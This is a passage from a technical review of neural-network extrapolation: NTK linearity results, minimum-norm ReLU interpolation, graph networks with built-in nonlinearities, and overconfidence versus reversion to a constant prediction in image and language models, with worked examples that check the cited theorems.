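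For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions. Along each one, they recorded the predictions from the edge of the training region outward for ten times the training range, then fitted a straight line to them and measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfectly straight line. In the main text, they report an R² above 0.99 in every case. In the appendix, they more carefully report that R² exceeded 0.99 in more than 96% of the results, and conclude that along most directions the function becomes linear immediately outside the data.

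That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, because R² can stay high over such a long stretch even when a function curves. If the data lie between −1 and 1, the test runs from 1 to 11, and the parabola x² scores 0.955 there. A function whose slope from 1 to 2 is twice its slope from 2 to 11 would score 0.997. So the test is good evidence that most of these networks are nearly straight over most of the stretch, but it could easily miss a bend just outside the data.

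The appendix also writes the networks without biases. Taken literally, this would make the test uninformative, because a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(tx) = t·f(x) for every positive t and so is exactly linear along every ray from the origin. With one input, such a network could not fit a parabola even inside the training range, so the tested networks presumably had biases.

These networks fall outside the theorem's assumptions because they had finite width, some had four layers, and training used ordinary step sizes, weight decay and in some cases the Adam optimiser. Their nearly linear extrapolation therefore does not seem to depend on the NTK regime. As the theorem would suggest, they extrapolated the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions badly. With suitable settings, they correctly extrapolated the L1 norm, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

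### Far from the data but near the origin

If all the training data lie far from the origin, an input can be far from every example and still be close to the origin, where Theorem 1 does not help. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies the extreme case for a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime. Kim shifts the whole training set infinitely far away in one direction and examines the learned function near the origin. In this limit the kernel takes the same leading value for every pair of training points, so the regression equations have no unique solution. Kim makes the solution unique by adding a vanishingly small constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

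The theorem concludes that the function near the origin is quadratic, with all derivatives beyond the second equal to zero. The preprint reports no experiments. A direct calculation supports the bend but not the exact parabola. With one input and a single training example very far to the right, the prediction near zero is proportional to

1/π + x + (2/π)x·arctan(x) = 0.318 + x + 0.637x² − 0.212x⁴ + …

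The fourth derivative is not zero. The proof differentiates the regression coefficients with respect to a unit's bias but seems to omit the change in the Gaussian density as that bias varies. So the function is roughly quadratic near the origin and straightens out on both sides, as Theorem 1 requires.

As in the example with r = 0.01, the bend appears because many random units switch near the origin, whether or not there are data there. Engineers usually subtract the mean from each input before training, which puts the origin in the middle of the data and avoids Kim's setting.

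### A different rule for the slope

In the NTK regime the hidden units barely move from their random starting positions. Ordinary training can move them to where a bend improves the fit, and weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, discourages bends that do not. In *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, Hanin (2021) determined which networks with one input and one hidden layer have the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data exactly. These networks include a linear term ax + b, and the penalty excludes this term and the biases.

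Earlier work showed that minimising this penalty amounts to minimising the total amount by which the slope changes along the line. A bend beyond the last example would add to that total without improving the fit. Hanin proves that every minimum-norm network continues the straight line through the last two data points indefinitely. In the two-point example this gives f(5) = 5, whereas the NTK gives 3.45.

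This rule makes the final slope very sensitive to noise. Suppose a third example, f(0.9) = 1.1, lies 0.2 above the line through the other two. The slope between the last two points is then −1, so the minimum-norm network predicts −3 at x = 5. The same example only lowers the NTK solution's final slope from 0.595 to 0.42. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) reviews this line of work and cites a result that minimum-norm regression can overfit moderately or catastrophically, depending on the error measure.

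The linear term also matters when there are very few data points. For a network without it, *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the penalty on a function as the larger of two quantities: the total change in slope, and the size of the sum of the final slopes on the left and right. The straight line through the two examples has final slopes of 1 and 1, so its penalty is 2. A function with slope 1 between the examples and slope ½ on either side has a penalty of 1, the lowest possible, and predicts 3 at x = 5. Any two final slopes between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 give the same penalty, so the prediction at x = 5 can be anywhere from 1 to 5. According to the paper, the second quantity matters only in extreme cases, such as very few points or an extreme slope.

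Nobody has settled whether gradient descent reaches these minimum-norm networks. Hanin considers it plausible if training starts from random weights and weight decay goes to zero. He also cites an earlier result that adding noise to the labels during stochastic gradient descent favours the same functions. All of this concerns networks with a single input variable, where "the last two data points" has a clear meaning.

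### Cross-entropy and changing features

Theorem 1 assumes squared loss, which reaches zero when the outputs equal the labels. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, because raising the correct class's logit always lowers it further. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, show that, as a result, the kernel of any finite network moves away from the NTK if training goes on long enough, however wide the network is. If the kernel on the training examples stayed close to the NTK, training would keep raising the logits, and the weights would have to grow without limit. The kernel is computed from gradients that depend on those weights, so it cannot stay fixed. Experiments on synthetic data and MNIST digits agreed with the proof.

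Yu and colleagues conclude that the NTK is not a good choice for studying classifiers. That is fair for training without end, but in practice training stops. Earlier papers that they cite fix the training time and let the width grow, and the kernel can still be a reasonable guide in that setting. In the two-point example, let the point at −1 belong to class B and the point at 1 to class A, and let f be the logit of A minus the logit of B. With a fixed kernel, cross-entropy training produces the same curve as before, multiplied by a factor that grows with training time. When confidence at the two examples reaches 99%, the gap between the logits is 4.6 there and 15.9 at x = 5, where class B has a probability of about 10⁻⁷. Longer training increases the gap at the data and the final slope in the same proportion.

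A fixed kernel also rules out feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representation to the task. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) therefore tracks the kernel as it changes during training. After 200 epochs on the digits 0 to 4, the gradients for those digits had formed separate clusters, while those for the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained entangled. The analysis predicts that inputs outside the training distribution receive "weak or ambiguous corrections" during training. The unseen digits are images of ordinary size, so the experiment does not measure a final slope. But it shows that the similarities between inputs, which determine the slope in the NTK formula, can depend heavily on what the network has learned. Once a finite network's kernel has changed this much, the NTK formula no longer gives the network's final slope.

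## When is a straight-line continuation correct?

A straight-line continuation is correct when the true relationship is also linear beyond the training data. Suppose the training data stop at x = 1, where the network matches the target's value and slope exactly. If the target is x², the network continues along 2x − 1 and predicts 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. If the target is √x, it predicts 5.5 at x = 10 instead of 3.16. If the target is 3x or |x|, its predictions are correct for all x > 1.

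Near the data, a straight line is often good enough for a curved target too. If the line matches the target's value and slope at the last example, its error at a distance s beyond that example is at most s²/2 times the largest second derivative along the way. For x² with the last example at x = 1, the error is s², which is 0.01 at x = 1.1 and 81 at x = 10.

Linear logits can also be correct. Suppose the inputs of class A are normally distributed around 1 and those of class B around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of A are exactly 2x, so a classifier is right to give B a probability of about two in a billion at x = 10. But this assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes, which isn't true of a reading of 1,000 from a faulty sensor.

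### Mirrored examples

Xu and colleagues give conditions under which training finds the right linear function. Their Lemma 1 considers a target β · x with a d-dimensional input x. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, a two-layer ReLU network trained on it with squared loss in the NTK regime equals β · x everywhere, so 2d well-chosen examples are enough.

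The lemma works because a hidden unit without a bias is active at x′ exactly when it is inactive at −x′. The closed form of the kernel gives κ(u) − κ(−u) = 2u, so

K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) = 2x · x′.

A mirrored pair of examples has opposite labels, so we can try giving them opposite coefficients α and −α in the kernel regression. The curved parts of the kernel then cancel, leaving a prediction that is a sum of terms 2αᵢ xᵢ · x, which is linear in x. With d linearly independent vectors xᵢ, this sum can match any β, even if the vectors aren't perpendicular. The regression has only one solution, so it must be this linear one.

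Xu and colleagues prove the lemma differently, with Lagrange multipliers. In one step, they claim that every hidden unit ends up with the same slope, which is possible only when there is a single input. The lemma still holds because the slopes average to β. They also ran the kernel regression on 100 randomly rotated sets of 2d points, and the test loss was zero to machine precision.

Lemma 1 uses the plain input x, whereas Theorem 1 appends a 1 to it for the bias. The mirror image of (1, 1) is then (−1, −1), which can't be an input because every input ends in 1. This is why two points are enough in the lemma, while the earlier kernel example with f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1 ended with a slope of 0.595.

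More data of the same kind barely helps. For one input and the target f(x) = x, solving the kernel regression with biases gives these final slopes, where the correct value is 1:

| Training range | Two endpoints only | Every point in the range |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.961 | 0.964 |

An infinitely wide network with biases doesn't continue a straight line correctly, even after training on unlimited, noise-free examples of it. The error is small only if the data extend well beyond the typical size of the initial biases, which is 1.

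### Data in every direction

Theorem 2 covers random training examples instead of hand-picked ones. It requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a sphere or a cube around the origin. As the number of examples grows, the learned function then converges to β · x at every input, however distant.

In the proof, Xu and colleagues divide the sample into blocks of 2d examples. Each block has some chance of landing close to a mirrored set, so the chance that none does shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. Nearby training points have similar kernels and therefore give similar predictions. The proof gives little information about realistic sample sizes, because with 32 input dimensions, the chance that a random direction falls within 10 degrees of a given one is below one in 10²⁰.

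Without biases, a ReLU network's output scales in proportion to distance along every ray from the origin, so its value at one nonzero point fixes its values on the whole ray. If the network fits a linear target at a nonzero point on every ray, it therefore matches the target everywhere, including at distances the training data don't cover.

If the training data miss some directions, the network can fail to extrapolate even a simple linear function. For example, a ReLU network in the NTK regime trained on f(x) = x with only positive inputs predicts 0 for every negative input. The units that are active on the training data are all inactive for negative inputs, so training never changes the output there. Linear regression would predict all of these values correctly, so Xu and colleagues describe their condition as stricter than the one for linear models.

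### What trained networks did

Experiments with finite networks mostly agree. Across many choices of depth, width, learning rate and batch size, the networks extrapolated linear targets successfully, unlike the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. For the linear targets, Xu and colleagues used 10,000 training examples with 1, 2 or 32 inputs, drawn from a cube or sphere extending 5 or 10 from the origin, and tested out to 20 or 50. These wide training ranges are the favourable case in the table above, so a linear target on the narrower range from −1 to 1 would have been a harder test.

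When the target was the L1 norm, which bends wherever an input changes sign, successful extrapolation depended on the hyperparameters. The same was true with a single input, where the target is |x|.

Xu and colleagues then removed directions from the training data for linear targets and left the test data unchanged. In one version, they fixed the first input at 0.1. In others, they kept the first k of 32 inputs positive in every training example, or negative in every one. With k equal to 1, 16 or 32, the training data could cover one half, one in 65,536 or one in 4.3 billion of all directions. They measured the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value. It was small when the training data covered every direction and much larger when it did not, though the paper only plots the errors on a logarithmic scale and does not tabulate them.

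An input that never varies in training plays the same role as the 1 appended for the bias. Even a linear regression with an intercept couldn't separate that input's effect from the intercept, so this failure isn't specific to ReLU networks. But when the inputs vary and keep one sign, linear regression recovers the target, while the ReLU network often does not.

Real datasets also lack certain combinations of features. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The condition of Theorem 2 then fails, which they suggest is one reason spurious correlations harm extrapolation.

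### Corners outside the data

For targets with bends, Rocha and colleagues separate two requirements. The target must be representable, meaning the architecture can compute it exactly. For a ReLU network, this means the target consists of finitely many linear pieces. The target must also be what they call observable, meaning the training data determine which representable function is the right one. In their account, this requires every bend to lie inside the training region.

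A straight-line continuation is correct for |x|, the standard example. The function has one corner, at zero, and a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers both sides and extrapolates with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them will not produce the other forty-seven, because nothing in its data shows where they are.

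A curved target fails the first requirement, and more data doesn't change that. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Going from 5 to 150 examples increased the number of bends in use only from 10 to 12, but cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra examples mainly improved the placement of the bends. A network that has learned the right slope at x = 3 still follows roughly the line 6x − 9 beyond that point.

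The two requirements are not sufficient. Rocha and colleagues claim that success returns "the moment" the target falls inside the representable class, but experiments by Xu and colleagues contradict this. Some of their networks failed on |x| even though the training data included the corner. A linear target has no corners, so positive examples alone should be enough, yet networks trained only on them often failed. The learned function can have a corner where the target has none. Extrapolation therefore depends on what gradient descent does in the unobserved region as well as on what the architecture can represent.

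### Building the nonlinearity into the network

Most useful tasks are not linear, but some become linear once a fixed operation handles the nonlinear part. Xu and colleagues tested this idea on graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, like towns connected by roads. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small MLP processes each neighbour's numbers together with those of the connecting edge, and the network usually adds up the results.

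Take the problem of finding the shortest path from a starting node. The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)],

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to node u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If two neighbours are 3 and 7 from the start, and their edges to u have lengths 4 and 1, the new distance is min(7, 8) = 7. A network that takes the minimum over neighbours leaves its MLP only the addition to learn, and addition is linear.

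A network that sums over neighbours must use its MLPs to compute the minimum. This fails for large values because the MLP applied to each neighbour is affine beyond its last bend. The sum of its outputs for two neighbours then depends only on the sum of their values. Candidate distances of 40 and 60 therefore produce the same total as 50 and 50, although the minimum is 40 for the first pair and 50 for the second.

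Xu and colleagues call their general hypothesis linear algorithmic alignment: a network can extrapolate well if its architecture or its input features contain the necessary nonlinear operations, so that its MLPs have only linear steps to learn. Multiplication, for example, becomes addition after taking logarithms. An activation function that resembles the target can help in a similar way. They tested the hypothesis on three tasks:

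| Task | Training data | Test data | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree (the most neighbours any node has) | 5,000 graphs with 20–30 nodes | 50–100 nodes | Maximum over nodes instead of a sum |
| Shortest path | 10,000 graphs with 20–40 nodes, edge lengths 1–5 | 50–70 nodes, edge lengths up to 10 | Minimum over neighbours instead of a sum |
| Velocities of three bodies under gravity | Distances of at least 30 m, central mass 100 kg | Distances of 1–20 m, or all masses doubled | Gravitational term added to the inputs |

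Each change greatly reduced the percentage error on the test data and made less difference within the training range. The paper again gives the errors only as plots.

In the maximum-degree task, the ordinary network has too little information to find the maximum. If all nodes have the same features, summing once over each node's neighbors and then over all nodes leaves only the total of all degrees. A path of four nodes has degrees 1, 2, 2 and 1, and a star of four nodes has degrees 3, 1, 1 and 1. Both total 6, but their maximum degrees are 2 and 3.

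Even with the right architecture, extrapolation also depends on the training graphs. Theorem 3 proves that, in the NTK regime, a one-layer graph network with a maximum over nodes learns the maximum degree if the training graphs vary enough. Each graph is described by a vector of four numbers: the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The theorem requires the vectors in the training set to span all four dimensions. Cycles violate this condition, and they are poor training data because their maximum degree is always 2. Networks trained on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has four neighbours had higher errors than those trained on trees or varied random graphs. Complete graphs, which join every pair of nodes, also violate the condition, because their largest and smallest degrees are equal. Networks trained on them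 still extrapolated well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For shortest paths, the error was highest when the training graphs were either very sparse or very dense.

The network's success on the gravity task shows that it can extrapolate sums, not that it learned Newton's law of gravitation. The added input for each pair of bodies is the other body's mass times the vector towards it, divided by the cube of the distance, which is the acceleration from Newton's law up to a constant. The network only has to add these terms and the current velocity.

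*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) later strengthened the case for shortest paths. Its proof assumes a network that fits certain training graphs closely. If the correct answers for two of these graphs differ by at least 2, a network with errors below 1 can't give both the same output, so its weights can't leave the relevant unit inactive on both. With the weights that the proof specifies, the network approximately performs one Bellman-Ford step on any graph in the class the proof covers.

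In all three tasks, people supplied the nonlinearity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right one requires domain knowledge or an extensive search over models. Rocha and colleagues claim much more broadly that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. They proposed this criterion, which they call exactness at inference, in a 2026 preprint, and it is contested. Under this criterion, any fitted approximation fails, even where its errors are tiny. The tangent to x² fails at x = 1.1, where it is off by 0.01, just as it does at x = 10. An engineer who needs predictions only slightly outside the data may care more about the size of the error than about whether the formula is exact.

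## Do image classifiers behave this way in practice?

Theorem 3.1 does not specify the distance at which a ReLU classifier becomes certain, so Hein and colleagues measured it on four normally trained image classifiers. One was a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits. The other three were ResNets, which are deeper convolutional networks with skip connections. They classified house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The researchers trained all four with weight decay, which tends to reduce overconfidence on its own.

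### Scaling up random noise

Each trial began with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues multiplied all the values by a factor α and looked for the smallest α, starting from 1, that gave a confidence of 99.9%. They always found one. Increasing α moves the image outward along a ray from the origin, as in the theorem. They also returned the scaled images to the permitted range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

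| Trained on | Median α | Norm of the scaled noise | Largest norm of a valid image | Above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 24 | 28 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 899 | 55 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 259 | 55 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 317 | 55 | 99.8% |

The medians cover 10,000 trials. The norms follow from the number of values per image, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for the others.

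For the three ResNets, the norm of the scaled noise is 5 to 16 times the largest norm a valid image can have, so these trials test what happens at large norms. Most of the MNIST trials do not, because the digit classifier becomes certain about noise at norms that valid images can have. At the median α, the noise has a larger norm than a typical digit (about 9) but a smaller one than an all-white image.

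The smallest α also doesn't locate the last bend. Confidence can reach 99.9% and fall again before the ray enters its final linear region.

The projected images are valid, but they no longer lie on the ray, and they look much alike. At α = 8.1, the projection sets 88% of the values to the maximum, which makes about two thirds of the pixels pure white. At α = 28.1, it sets 96% to the maximum. The 10,000 trials on SVHN are therefore closer to one test repeated 10,000 times, and they may mostly show that the classifier is certain about nearly blank white pictures. This is still clear overconfidence on valid images, but it is weak evidence about other unfamiliar pictures.

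### The objection from bounded inputs

Moving outward along a ray brightens an image until its brightest pixel is white, so every ray leaves the range of valid pixel values at a finite distance. If engineers centre and rescale the pixel values before training, moving outward raises the contrast instead, but the range is still finite.

The theorem does not limit what a classifier does within that range. ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as we like. One such function classifies digits correctly and assigns a probability of 10% to every class for anything clearly different. The theorem would still hold for a network that approximated this function, because the network would become certain somewhere outside the permitted range.

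Hein and colleagues also recorded the mean confidence of the same four classifiers on valid images:

| Trained on | Test images | Other picture datasets | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% |

In all 19 comparisons, the classifiers were less confident on the unfamiliar images than on the test images. They were still far too confident, since total uncertainty would mean 10% confidence for the three datasets with ten classes and 1% for CIFAR-100.

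The averages also hide a large overlap. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's own test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise. With the same rule, the digit classifier accepts only 12% of the clothing pictures and almost none of the noise.

### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this drop in confidence belongs to a more general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, they find, a network's predictions tend to approach one constant. This constant is often close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best prediction available to a network that ignores its input:

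f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and y₁ to y_N are the training labels. The OCS depends on the loss:

- With cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each class in the training set.
- With squared error, it is the average label.
- With the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network predicts a mean and a spread, it is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

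With ten equally common classes, the OCS assigns each class a probability of 10%. But if 95% of the patients in a medical dataset are healthy, the OCS predicts "healthy" with 95% confidence. Moving towards the OCS therefore leads to low-confidence predictions only if the training classes are reasonably balanced.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data in some known way, such as corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, clip art of furniture, blurred faces, or skin lesions from patients in other countries. The one text dataset contained Amazon reviews by different groups of users. They trained the networks to classify with cross-entropy, to predict rewards with squared error, or to estimate continuous quantities with the Gaussian loss.

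The OOD score measures how far a dataset has shifted from the training data. It comes from a second, simpler classifier trained to distinguish the two datasets. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a separate network pretrained on ImageNet. The score is the average probability that the classifier correctly assigns to new data being from the new dataset. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two datasets, and 1 means it always can.

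The score has limits, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. If the test set contains only one familiar kind of training image, the score is high because the mix of images differs from that in the training set, even though the network may handle every image well. The score also can't exceed 1, so it can't rank datasets that are all easy to recognise, and it doesn't measure the norm.

For classifiers, they measured the distance to the OCS with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When all K classes are equally common, this distance is

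log K − H,

where H is the entropy of the prediction. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for a fully certain prediction and zero for a uniform one. A prediction of 50% for one class, with the rest spread evenly, is at a distance of 0.51. They averaged the distances of the individual predictions. This matters because an average of many confident but conflicting predictions can itself look like the OCS.

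As the OOD score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution, fairly consistently across the datasets, the three losses and both types of architecture. Only the Gaussian networks can show that this is not just every output shrinking towards zero, because their predicted spread increased with the shift.

The evidence for transformers is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The only transformer tested was DistilBERT, a small language model, and it was tested only on Amazon reviews. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the new users' reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident on their mistakes even when the data are familiar, so this selection alone would produce some movement towards the OCS. The image results come from convolutional networks and don't depend on this selection.

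### Why the features shrink

Suppose training gives one unit in a layer the weights (3, 0.01). The input features (2, 0) then add 6 to the unit's total, but (0, 2) adds only 0.02, although both vectors have the same length. The unit is therefore much more sensitive to the first direction than to the second.

According to Kang and colleagues, this happens on a larger scale throughout a trained network. The features of training images lie mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside these directions, so the layer passes on less of the signal. After several layers, the biases largely determine the output.

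They checked each step on a four-layer MNIST network and a ResNet for CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs. In the later layers, the size of Wφ fell steadily as the shift increased, and the share of the features lying in the directions that W amplifies also fell. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the OCS. A larger ResNet trained on ImageNet showed the same trends, as did smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

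An experiment on networks trained without labels supports part of this account. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trained two such networks, SimCLR and SimSiam, on CIFAR-10 images. These networks learn to give similar feature vectors to altered copies of the same image. The vectors were slightly shorter for CIFAR-10 test images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern. These networks don't output class probabilities, so the experiment supports the claim that features shrink but not the claim about the OCS.

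### What Theorem 4.1 proves

Kang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case, a deep ReLU network without biases that separates two classes labelled −1 and 1. The loss is exp(−y·f(x)), training proceeds in infinitesimal steps, and every input has a norm of at most 1.

The argument starts from earlier results on such networks. After suitable rescaling, training favours small weights that still give y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. In a deep and wide network, the smallest weights that achieve this form matrices close to rank one, so each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction. Training examples must have sizeable features in these directions, because otherwise y·f(x) could not reach 1.

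Theorem 4.1 states what happens to inputs that miss them. If the features in any one layer have an average component of at most ε along that layer's direction, the average size of the output is, up to a constant factor, at most

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants.

This bound is too loose to establish the conclusion. For fixed constants, the second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, and C₀ is at least 1. So even if ε is zero, the bound for a very deep network is no lower than 1, the output that the training examples reach. The proof contains a tighter expression, √(C^(2/L)(L + 1)/L − 1) for another constant C, which shrinks like 1/√L, but the next line drops the −1. Keeping the −1 would probably repair the theorem. The proof also assumes that training finds the smallest possible weights, while the earlier results guarantee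 only a stationary point of the weight-minimization problem.

Even a repaired theorem would show only that outputs are small if unfamiliar inputs miss the important directions. The measurements above are the evidence for the hypothesis that they usually do.

A further result covers a network with a single bias, added to the output. Training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. If those examples are evenly split between the classes, the bias is zero, and the network assigns 50% to each class for an input with no remaining signal. This matches the OCS for balanced data.

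### Making the default cautious

If a network falls back on its OCS, an engineer can choose a loss whose OCS is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this with a system that earns 1 point for a correct class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Their network predicted the reward for each action rather than the class, and the system took the action with the highest predicted reward.

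With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right 10% of the time and earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the OCS abstains.

On four image datasets, the reward network abstained more often as the shift increased. A standard classifier earned about as much on familiar images but fell further behind as the shift increased, because it never abstained. As an upper bound, Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier calibrated on the shifted images themselves. It answered only when its confidence p was above 80%, where the expected reward p − 4(1 − p) is positive. The reward network came much closer to this upper bound than to the standard classifier.

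The standard classifier is easy to beat, however, because it had no way to abstain. A fairer comparison would calibrate it on familiar images only and let it abstain when its confidence is below 80%. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the new loss and how much from being allowed to abstain. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not as good as the best existing ones.

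### Where reversion fails

Kang and colleagues report two clear exceptions. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than the originals, but the predictions moved away from the OCS. The altered digits also produced larger features than normal digits in every layer. An optimiser can evidently push an image into the directions that the weights amplify. This is consistent with the results of Hein and colleagues, who altered noise to raise confidence and found that all four of their classifiers had a mean confidence of 100% on it.

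The other exception arose without an adversary, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the OCS when the faces were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Both the features and the predicted ages grew with this noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles, but they aren't sure. If they are right, whether a strange image gets a cautious prediction depends on whether it contains something that the network learned to detect.

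### How both findings can be true

A ReLU classifier can be unsure about every strange image within the permitted range and still become certain when those images are scaled up. Take ten classes with equal intercepts, and suppose that along some ray one logit has a slope that exceeds each of the others by g. The confidence at distance t is then

1 / (1 + 9e⁻ᵍᵗ).

In a familiar direction, g might be 1. In a direction that the weights nearly ignore, it might be 0.01:

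| Distance t | Confidence if g = 1 | Confidence if g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 10.1% |
| 9 (typical digit) | 99.9% | 10.8% |
| 28 (all-white digit image) | above 99.99% | 12.8% |
| 100 | above 99.99% | 23.2% |
| 500 | above 99.99% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | 99.96% |

With a slope gap of 0.01, no valid digit image can raise confidence above 12.8%, so an experimenter would see a prediction close to the OCS. The same classifier's confidence passes 99.9% at a distance of about 910. With a small slope gap, confidence still approaches 100%, but at a greater distance, because the biases stay fixed while the features grow with the input.

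The networks in Theorem 4.1 show this most directly. They have no biases, so their outputs grow in proportion to the input. If an unfamiliar input of norm 1 has an output of 0.01, the same input multiplied by 1,000 has an output of 10. The restriction to norms of at most 1 is essential because, without it, the outputs could stay small only if they were exactly zero.

The SVHN classifier behaves similarly. Its mean confidence was 72% on blurred noise, compared with 98% on house numbers. Unblurred noise typically had to be 28 times brighter before confidence reached 99.9%.

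Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both findings are correct in their own settings. The relevant differences between those settings are the direction and norm of the input. Rocha and colleagues instead limit divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, partly because a softmax output "cannot diverge". The logits behind it can still diverge, though, and Hein and colleagues observed the resulting near-certainty in softmax classifiers with up to 3,072 inputs. Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks without normalisation too, so normalisation doesn't explain the difference either.

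Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an obviously absurd value because it arouses less suspicion. This is a fair warning for a regression network that outputs a single number. An age estimate of 35, for example, looks the same whether the network based it on something in the photograph or defaulted to the average.

### Newer vision and language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use valid inputs, so they are more relevant to the findings of Kang and colleagues than to the theorem. Some use only inputs close to the training data. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that its CIFAR-10 classifiers gave a median top probability above 0.99999 on ordinary evaluation images. Classifiers are therefore often nearly certain close to the training data too, where they are usually right.

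*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven released models that reconstruct a scene from photographs and assign a confidence to every pixel. On 13 datasets, the models were overconfident wherever the true geometry was available, especially where their confidence was highest. In a separate experiment, a confidence output trained to the optimum of its loss was well calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on new ones. The images were all valid, so overconfidence doesn't require scaling the inputs, and it doesn't require a softmax either. Within an image, confidence still ranked the errors correctly.

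Vision-language models can state their confidence in words. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked several of these models about increasingly degraded pictures. In one example, Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. As the blur increased, its stated confidence fell to 70%, then rose to 75% when it wrongly placed the scene at Lake Como. In another, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, later reported a blue blanket with 90%, and finally declined to answer. These are individual examples, and a percentage written in an answer is not a softmax probability. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) studies the difference between stated and internal confidence in two smaller models, also using degraded images.

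The closest counterpart to the OCS experiments for language models is *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), in which Kang, Wallace and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the original model gave the correct answer a low probability. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each letter. When those answers were half B and half C, the predictions approached 50% for each of those two letters. The default prediction therefore came from the unfamiliar part of the training data rather than from all of it.

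The same study shows that such a default can also be overconfident. The researchers trained models to judge whether an answer was correct, and in one version every unfamiliar training example had a correct answer. As predicted, these models moved towards a constant output on unfamiliar test questions, but that output was certainty that the answer was correct, so they increasingly rated wrong answers as correct too.

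Two studies of language models provide only indirect evidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that language models' predictions had lower entropy on text they had written themselves than on text from other models. This is consistent with models being less confident on less familiar inputs, but all the text was ordinary. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measured the next-word probabilities of seven models over 31,200 generations and never found a uniform distribution, even when the prompt had no meaningful content. That doesn't count against reversion to the optimal constant solution (OCS), which for a language model is the frequency of each word or word fragment in the training text. This distribution isn't uniform, because some words and fragments are far more common than others.

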